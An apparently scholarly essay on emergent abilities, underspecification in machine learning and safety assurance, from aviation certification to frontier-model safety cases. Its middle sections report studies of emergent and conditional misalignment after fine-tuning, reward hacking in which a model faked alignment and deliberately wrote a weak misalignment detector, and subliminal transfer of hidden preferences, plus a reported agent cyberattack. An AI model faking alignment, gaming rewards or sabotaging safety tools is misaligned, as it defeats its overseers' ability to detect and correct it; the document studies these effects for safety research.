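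These were forecasts about models that already existed, and the researchers left out cases where all the models scored zero or all scored above zero. Their best results on Delphi also needed a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds for most amounts of computation, but 10.2 points with only one. Developers of very large models can seldom afford to repeat the final run. They can repeat the smaller runs to improve the forecast, but it would still describe a typical final run rather than their particular one.

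*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its record so far. The network's average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not been trained on. Such predictions could save money during a training run. But they do not explain why a score rises, so engineers would have to retest the network whenever they changed their methods substantially.

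### Does a predictable ability still count as emergent?

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent only if researchers cannot forecast it from smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, use nearly the opposite test. They require a simpler, higher-level description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. Under this test, emergence does not have to be sudden, and a sudden rise in a test score is evidence of emergence only if researchers also find the new organisation behind it.

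Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- The system organises itself in a new way as it grows.
- It changes abruptly, and the new state needs a new description.
- It uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- It can use what it learned from one task on others.

They also distinguish systems such as quartz crystals, whose properties come from many simple, similar parts, from systems that take in knowledge from a complicated environment. A language model is the second kind, because training adjusts each of its parameters to a huge body of text. Researchers therefore have to identify both an ability and the mechanism inside the model that produces it, rather than only point out that a complicated ability came from simple neurons.

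A single score for Howe's previous-token head, used in place of all the model's parameters, predicts when induction will appear. This is a small step towards a simpler description of the model, and it makes induction a better candidate for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. It also makes induction a worse candidate if emergence means an ability that nobody could predict. Induction is still emergent in the broader sense of a property that nobody explicitly built.

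In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks that arguments about metrics and thresholds overlook the main source of emergence, the neural approach itself. People can follow each rule that a conventional program applies, but a network's ability to recognise cats is spread over its parameters and belongs to the network as a whole. Havlík argues that nobody can derive such abilities from the behaviour of single neurons, because networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to initial conditions. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the weights again at random.

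This explains well why two runs can differ, but it does not show that abilities are unpredictable. Havlík compares networks to the weather. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can predict how wet the season usually is. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues could not tell in advance which seeds would succeed, but the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. However, a program can be hard to predict even when we can follow each of its rules. The quickest way to learn a cellular automaton's later states is often to run it.

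### Abilities that nobody has listed

Every successful forecast starts with something a person chose to measure. To forecast average loss, developers need only a collection of text and some smaller models. To forecast a test score with hints, they also need questions with worked solutions. To forecast when an ability will appear, they need to know what comes before it, and Howe acknowledges that researchers do not know the precursors of most abilities that worry people. van Adrichem and colleagues hope their method will help safety teams predict dangerous abilities, but someone would first have to write a test for each one.

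Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people probably did not know everything existing language models could do when given a few examples in a prompt. No method can yet take a description of the data, architecture and loss and list the abilities that training will produce. Before GPT-3, a forecaster could have extended a curve for translation or arithmetic, but would have had none for learning a new task from a description in the prompt.

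Researchers have looked for a warning signal that does not depend on a particular ability. Howe tried a measure that needed no information about the right answers, using networks that memorise their training examples long before they learn to handle new ones. In early tests, it gave a warning 34,200 steps ahead. In new runs, it raised false alarms in networks that never learned, and he concluded that it had mostly been detecting changes he had made to the training. The learning coefficient λ can show that something in a small model is changing, but engineers still have to test the model or look inside it to find out what it learned.

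## Does the training target determine what the model becomes?

Developers who cannot list a model's future abilities can still choose its training target, the measurable goal that includes the loss or reward. Choosing the right target may not be enough to control the model's properties, because many different models can meet the same target equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs.

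### Two detectors without errors

A detector with two weights shows how this happens. It gives each image the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how clearly the image shows walking legs and x₂ how clearly it shows a head and shoulders. In the training images the two always appear together, so x₁ and x₂ both equal some value x, and the correct score is also x. The squared-error loss on an image is then

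½x²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. The slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent always moves them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value, which depends on the seed.

| Seed | Weights at the start (w₁, w₂) | Weights after training | Score for a walker (1, 1) | Score for a wheelchair user (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
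| 11 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 12 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both detectors are right on every image like those in training, so no test with such images could distinguish them. At SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, the detector from seed 11 misses the wheelchair user and the one from seed 12 does not. Adding a million more images of people walking to the training set would not remove this difference, but adding images of wheelchair users would, because only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 fits both kinds of image.

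D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in practical systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so training had constrained some properties much less than others.

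Models first trained on a much larger collection of images were more accurate on every test, but their scores still varied by 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.09 points on ordinary ones. Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but differently on images from a new type of camera.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such failures from those that the data makes unavoidable. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, and one classifier learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Because the ink does predict the diagnosis in those photographs, the most accurate model has to use it, and retraining with a new seed would not help. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal underspecification but not a fault that every run shares. Shared faults are a particular concern with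 large language models, because developers usually adapt many models from a single trained one.

### Insecure code and enslaved humans

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered one shared tendency by accident when they fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper in *Nature*. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour emergent misalignment.

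Control experiments helped to show what caused emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational data still taught the model to write flawed code, but the request implied something different about whoever wrote the answer.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the educational data used in this second control did make GPT-4.1 misaligned, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They found the same pattern when they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they also told the model to format its answer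 as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the conditional misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions would conclude that the further training had fixed it.

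### Was it predictable?

A model could have met the fine-tuning target by learning to write insecure code and nothing else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why training tends to produce broad misalignment instead. They compared models fine-tuned on various narrow data sets and found that, in most cases, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. They then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, but no run learned the advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. The broad misalignment was therefore not just an accident of how the optimiser ran, though they tried this search on only one combination of model and data.

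Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the prior model, from which fine-tuning starts, has a large influence on the outcome. Its internal activations on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers were afterwards. The researchers point out that the prior model cannot be the whole explanation, because then every data set would produce misalignment on the same questions. They also fine-tuned models on real answers about chemistry from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but even the up-voted ones caused some. Fine-tuning may partly undo earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains.

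Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make a stronger claim about predictability. They ran the model on the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning it, averaged its activations, and measured how far its activations on each of 822 test questions lay from this average. The closer a question was to the average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73.

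This correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. They reported the layer of each network where it was strongest, though many other layers gave similar results. For three of the four data sets, the closest questions were also the most open-ended, so they may simply leave more room for a harmful answer. The method predicts which questions will bring out misbehaviour once someone knows to look for it, but nobody had used it to foresee the effect before Betley and colleagues found it by accident.

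Li and colleagues' experiments on data format are more persuasive. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure programs as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona does not easily account for this, since the content implied the same persona in both formats. When they instead prompted models to act out an evil persona, harm did not depend on distance at all. They also extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, so a single "evil direction" does not seem to account for all cases. Other researchers have found features for misaligned personas inside fine-tuned models, and these could still contribute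 to misalignment in some of them.

### What counts as a misaligned answer

All these rates depend on how the answers are judged. Researchers usually ask another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100, and Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between their judge's scores and a person's. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with other judges or thresholds. Many studies also rely on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced.

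Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They used two judges from different companies and excluded items from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. For nearly every harmful data set, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

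Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 0% to 20% gives a Δ of 0.2, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%. The measure therefore magnifies increases in behaviours that were already common, such as deception, which had rates of 46% to 70% before fine-tuning.

Eight models were fine-tuned on 13 data sets each. On the eight usual questions, models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. The usual questions gave a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall, but were much worse at showing in what way it had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

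A model that has lost ability can also look misaligned. If fine-tuning damages its medical knowledge, for example, it may give dangerous advice without any change in its general tendencies. EMERGE therefore tests science, mathematics and instruction following separately, and flags any model whose average score on these tests falls by more than five points while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, the most misaligned of the eight models, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Another model lost 5.9 points but became only moderately misaligned, which suggests that lost ability does not explain the whole effect. Each combination of model and data had only one seed, so the size of these differences could change with another run.

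### Learning to cheat

Researchers had chosen the insecure code examples to be bad. In November 2025, Anthropic reported similar misbehaviour in a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Its researchers gave the model hints about how to manipulate the reward and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

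Anthropic tried to correct the model by rewarding answers that people preferred. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that exploiting the reward was acceptable, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating had the opposite effect.

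Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any tests ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests involving blackmail and framing a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but scored about the same on these misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from these prompts in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in models fine-tuned on examples, prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can later trigger misalignment, even when they mean the opposite.

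In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with and without the inoculation prompt had the same programming problems and reward, and learned to cheat in the same way. But the prompt, a single sentence of context, changed what else they learned. This is some of the best evidence that the training target alone does not determine what a model becomes, and that developers can influence what the target leaves undetermined.

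### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can also pick up a property from data that contains no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher language model, biased towards a particular animal, write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on what was left. The student came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that helps to explain it.

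Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, θ₀, and that training has moved the teacher a small distance Δ away from them. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each visible output when each parameter rises slightly. The teacher's visible outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

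ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖². This is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the visible outputs. If the teacher had changed by one small step that strengthened a preference, the student's step would tend to strengthen that preference too.

In a toy example, a model has two parameters, a and b. Its visible output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 1, so its output rises by 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a student that imitates this output raises both a and b by 0.1, so its preference for owls grows although it was trained only on the sum. But if the student had started from different parameters, its output might instead be a − b, and imitating the same rise would lower b.

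The theorem covers only one small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that later steps are not guaranteed to keep pointing towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether they do, using small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had an output for each digit and three spare outputs with no meaning. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's spare outputs, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

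The update that improved the match on spare outputs was nearly perpendicular to the one that would have improved digit recognition, but the two were slightly aligned at 78% of training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight alignment, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism also operates over a full training run, at least in these small networks.

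Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, since the student can recover the right bias from the numbers only if the two networks have similar internal structures. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with many versions of Pythia-160M. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

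| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also transferred between models with different starting points more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually very weak. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer but does not rule out transfer without one. In the OLMo models, sharing the training text mattered slightly more than sharing the initial parameters.

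Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in the data. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, so that only the frequency of each number remained. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, depending on the model and the preference, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal direction similar to the one that produces the teacher's bias. It reports that ordinary gradient descent could not transfer this direction, but Tang and colleagues succeeded with a much higher learning rate.

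Researchers have a formal explanation for subliminal learning, an unplanned property, and at least one experiment confirmed the explanation by removing the proposed cause. Subliminal learning also complicates the proposal to count the data set as part of the specification, because a reviewer could read every number in the training data without learning that it would make the model favour owls.

### Putting the specification in words

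Some developers try to close the gap by writing down how the whole model should behave. OpenAI has published a Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies use these texts, which are written in ordinary language, in training. The texts are closer to requirements in Jackson's sense than to specifications, since nobody can check mechanically whether an answer was honest or caused harm.

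Principles written in ordinary language can also conflict. If a user asks what dose of a medicine is lethal, a model told to be helpful and to prevent harm has reason to answer if the user is a nurse and to refuse if the user is in despair. Developers can rank the principles, but the model still has to judge which situation it is in, and it has to learn that judgement from examples in training.

Developers also need to know whether a model that has learned such a text will follow it. Jose and Stastny tested a simple case. Before teaching Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable behaviour that helps developers find flaws. By the usual measures, the model had adopted this view. It expressed the view when asked, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. If the model really held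 this view, learning to cheat should not have led to wider misbehaviour, just as with inoculation prompts.

Instead, the models became more misaligned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance that all four runs with them would score higher than all five without them would be 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. When they wrote documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, an association the model did not already have, the models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions.

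These documents were much narrower than a constitution, and Llama is not one of today's strongest models, so the failure may not carry over to the methods large companies use. But related work gives some reason for caution. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of training on documents about good behaviour often did not survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. In another study, Khursheed and colleagues found that such documents added nothing to fine-tuning on conversations that followed a constitution.

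The results also show that asking a model about its principles, or giving it only typical requests, can miss failures of adherence. Jose and Stastny's models would have passed a test of what they professed, and the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on diluted insecure code would have passed a test of ordinary conversation more than 97% of the time. A useful adherence test would have to include the later training that developers plan to do and the contexts in which the model learned its bad behaviour, though developers do not always know those contexts.

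### Outside the target, or outside any specification?

One reading of this evidence is that the properties of learned systems cannot be fully specified, even in principle, because whatever target people write, some models that meet it will behave badly in a way nobody thought to exclude. The other reading is that the target, the data and the prior model together determine these properties, so the target is only part of the specification.

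The two-weight detector supports the second reading. The target allowed infinitely many pairs of weights, but anyone who knew the starting weights could have calculated the final ones exactly. With the right additional images, the final weights would not have depended on the starting ones at all. The larger experiments also support this reading. Misalignment varied with the format of the data, a sentence in the prompt and what the prior model had already learned. The transfer of preferences depended heavily on whether the models shared a starting point. If these properties were beyond any specification, such changes should not have affected them so consistently.

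But developers can know what fixes a property and still be unable to specify it. A prior model with billions of parameters cannot serve as a specification, because people cannot read it. It is also the product of earlier training, with properties that nobody specified. The seed adds more chance, as it does for abilities that only some runs acquire. The second reading therefore seems right about causes, while the first describes fairly well what developers can write down today. Learning theory could narrow the difference by making more of these dependencies calculable, as the subliminal learning theorem does for a single step.

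In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, results varied widely with the prior model, even though all eight models used the same 13 data sets, loss and training settings. The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last figure may be partly due to the fine-tuning method, which adjusted fewer of the components that pass information between tokens in that model's unusual architecture. Even so, a developer who changes only the prior model cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

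## Does a well-controlled process show that the model is sound?

A regulator approving a learned system can look at measurements of the model and records of how the company developed it. Ritz and colleagues' process model would make such records exact, but it rests on the untested assumption that a better process leads to better software. Specialists disagree about how far that assumption holds when the software gets its behaviour from training.

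### Why safety engineers rely on process

Safety engineers came to rely on process because nobody can test software long enough to show that it almost never fails. A team that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs about 3/p trials without a failure (the 3/n bound).

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free operation needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
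| 1 in 1,000 images | 3,000 images | |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 340 years to supply the evidence, and any change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both published in 1993, concluded that testing cannot establish such rates.

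Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a tester may expect after a good run. Suppose someone considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand and then watches a system work for t hours without a failure. The probability that it works for another x hours is

t / (t + x)

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but if it films the same two pedestrians throughout, the team has learned about only two people. The calculations also assume a fixed environment. Suppose a detector fails on one image in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at dusk. If dusk makes up 1% of the images, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%. If winter raises that share to 20%, the same detector fails on about 0.41% of images, nearly 14 times the earlier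 rate.

Redundancy would help if programs failed independently. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would then all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. However, Butler and Finelli also saw no practical way to establish independence by testing. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Detectors that learned from the same images probably share faults too.

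Regulators therefore look beyond test results to how developers worked, and they demand more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

### How aviation rules expose unintended code

Aviation regulators generally accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for software on aircraft. Developers assign each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. They have to meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where it would be a minor problem. Meeting the objectives does not justify claiming a particular failure rate.

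Two of the required practices together expose behaviour that nobody asked for. Traceability means developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can follow the links in both directions. Structural coverage means they measure which parts of the code ran during those tests.

Suppose an aircraft has to sound a warning when it is below 200 metres with its wheels up. The testers write their tests from this requirement without looking at the code. But the programmer has left in a line that silences the warning while a maintenance switch is on. No requirement covers the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage tool marks the line as never executed. Somebody then has to explain why. The testers may have missed a case, the requirements may lack an entry for maintenance, or the line may not belong in the code.

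Developers of level A software must also show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. For "below 200 metres and wheels up", three tests are enough: one with both parts true, one with only the first part false, and one with only the second part false. This is a demanding search for unintended behaviour, but it works only on behaviour that can be traced to specific code. It also cannot reveal a requirement that everyone forgot, because no code was written for it.

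### Full coverage of a faulty detector

The two-weight pedestrian detector passes this search even when it is faulty. Its code multiplies the signals for walking legs and for a head and shoulders by their weights, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds 0.448. Seed 11 gave it weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and seed 12 gave it 0.2 and 0.8.

| Test image | New code executed | Detector from seed 11 | Detector from seed 12 |
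|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | The calculation and the branch that reports a pedestrian | 1.0, reported | 1.0, reported |
| Empty street | The branch that reports nothing | 0, nothing reported | 0, nothing reported |
| Wheelchair user | None | 0.3, missed | 0.8, reported |

Two tests run every line and both branches, so a coverage tool would report full coverage for both detectors. Every line also serves the requirement to detect pedestrians. The detectors have identical code, so inspecting it could not show that one of them misses wheelchair users. Checking that the tests involve every parameter would not help, because the test with the person walking already uses both weights. An engineer could trace the number 0.3 to a training run, but not to a requirement.

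Khlaaf and Ryan give the general reason in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York. Formal methods traditionally assume that engineers can determine what a system does from how they designed and implemented it. In machine learning, they write, citing a 2003 NASA report, the design determines how systems learn, "but not what they will learn". They are also doubtful about proofs that small changes to an input do not change the output, because nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the output should be stable.

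They did find a use for conventional analysis. They ran a commercial bug finder on the source code of YOLO, the family of detectors to which SMIRK's belongs. The tool reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. In a demonstration program, two processes could also use the same stored camera image at once, which might corrupt it. These faults are good reasons to control the process around a model, but a developer could fix them all and still have the detector from seed 11.

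EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, attributes the difficulty instead to the technology's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" (*WG-114*, the page of its working group on AI). This description seems misleading for the models that aircraft makers want to certify first, because their weights no longer change after training. Once its weights are fixed, the detector from seed 11 misses the same wheelchair user every time, although nobody chose that behaviour.

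### Learning assurance

Aircraft makers have practical reasons to want these rules replaced. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily handle.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls its replacement learning assurance. It covers the planned work by which a team justifies its confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on unseen inputs. EASA draws the process as a W, whereas conventional development is drawn as a V with the code at the bottom. On the first downstroke, the team derives requirements for the learned component, collects data to match them and trains a model. On the way up to the middle peak, it checks the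 trained model on held-back data. On the second downstroke, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, where coarser rounding or a different chip may alter its outputs. On the last stroke, they test the converted model and work back up to the original requirements. Someone independent also checks the data and the learning.

Unlike code coverage, the W sets requirements for the data, so a reviewer can ask why the data contains no wheelchair users. It also requires the team to give evidence that the model generalises. It is less clear how to meet either requirement convincingly. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to comply.

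The industry standard that would set out the details is late. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlines what a new one would need. The new standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of the year. EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft to public comment that August, by which time the committee's target had moved to June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A supporting report on the changes the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

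### One requirement through AMLAS

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that is already in use. It has six stages, and the team produces part of a safety case at each one. We can see what each stage contributes by following one of SMIRK's requirements, that the detector raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The requirement exists because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

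| AMLAS stage | What the records show | What measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The car must not brake unless a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | |
| Safety requirements | Reviewers inspected the limit of 0.1% | |
| Data | The team specified the images, including some of simple shapes, and held some back for testing | |
| Learning | The team recorded the architecture, settings and training run | False alarms in 0.42% of test images |
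| Verification | People who had not trained the model tested it | A second component kept false alarms below the limit, but raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2% |
| Deployment | The team described how the model fits into the car | Braking began on time in all 25 simulated encounters; two ended in a collision |

A measurement showed that the false alarm rate was four times too high, which a reviewer could not have predicted from the first three rows. The records are useful for showing how the team met its limit. A regulator who saw only the final false alarm rate would not know that the remedy also reduced detections.

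The records also affect how far we can trust a measurement. Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of new images, but 30% of the test images had slipped into the training data and the model has memorised them. The test will show an error rate of 1.4%. Repeating the test would give the same figure and would not reveal the leak, but a log of the training images would. The records can also show how many training runs the team discarded. Such facts would belong in the credibility and provenance fields of Shaw's credentials.

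This is a strong argument for process evidence, and it is more modest than Ritz and colleagues' argument. It treats a well-controlled process as a reason to believe the measurements of the model, so it does not apply to properties that nobody measured.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The SMIRK team wrote an AMLAS data specification for simulated pedestrians, but nobody can write one for a general-purpose language model. Researchers have still proposed safety cases for frontier models (the most capable ones). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) revisits the foundations of the idea and defines a safety case in terms of a given context of use.

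That context is hard to supply. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student at York, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider harm only from its intended use. For SMIRK, the conditions were clear weather and one pedestrian on a simulated road. A language model that answers questions on any subject has no comparable list of conditions, and some of its users will try to misuse it. If it can also run programs and use the internet, its boundary becomes uncertain. Long doubts that anyone knows how to apply the engineers' methods to highly capable AI without first solving scientific problems about how such systems work.

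Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They agree that the conventional approach breaks down, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Many AI systems also do tasks with no agreed right answer, so developers can claim only that the system is no worse than what people used before, which may itself never have passed a safety assessment. And a company that builds on another company's model may find that an update has changed what it assessed.

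Their remedy is to make each step of the argument explicit. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as the results of trying to make the model carry out that attack. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, that means explaining why a model that fails in the test would also fail elsewhere, for instance because the testers had better tools than an attacker would. Emergent properties make this argument fragile. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, for example, a model did give good answers to ordinary questions, but it would have been wrong to infer that it behaved well elsewhere.

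Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including experiments, studies of a model's internal mechanisms, expert judgement, formal methods and data from use. Records of development are not a separate family, but they would enter the case through the tools that Lee and colleagues propose. These tools would link each risk to the measures against it and to the latest test results, and would update the case whenever the developers changed the design. Linking risks to measurements, rather than requirements to code as DO-178C does, is sensible because the code explains so little of a learned model's behaviour.

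### Arguing for a training run

Most safety cases concern a finished system. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had, among other things, more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it would act as people intended.

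In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described what such evidence might look like. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

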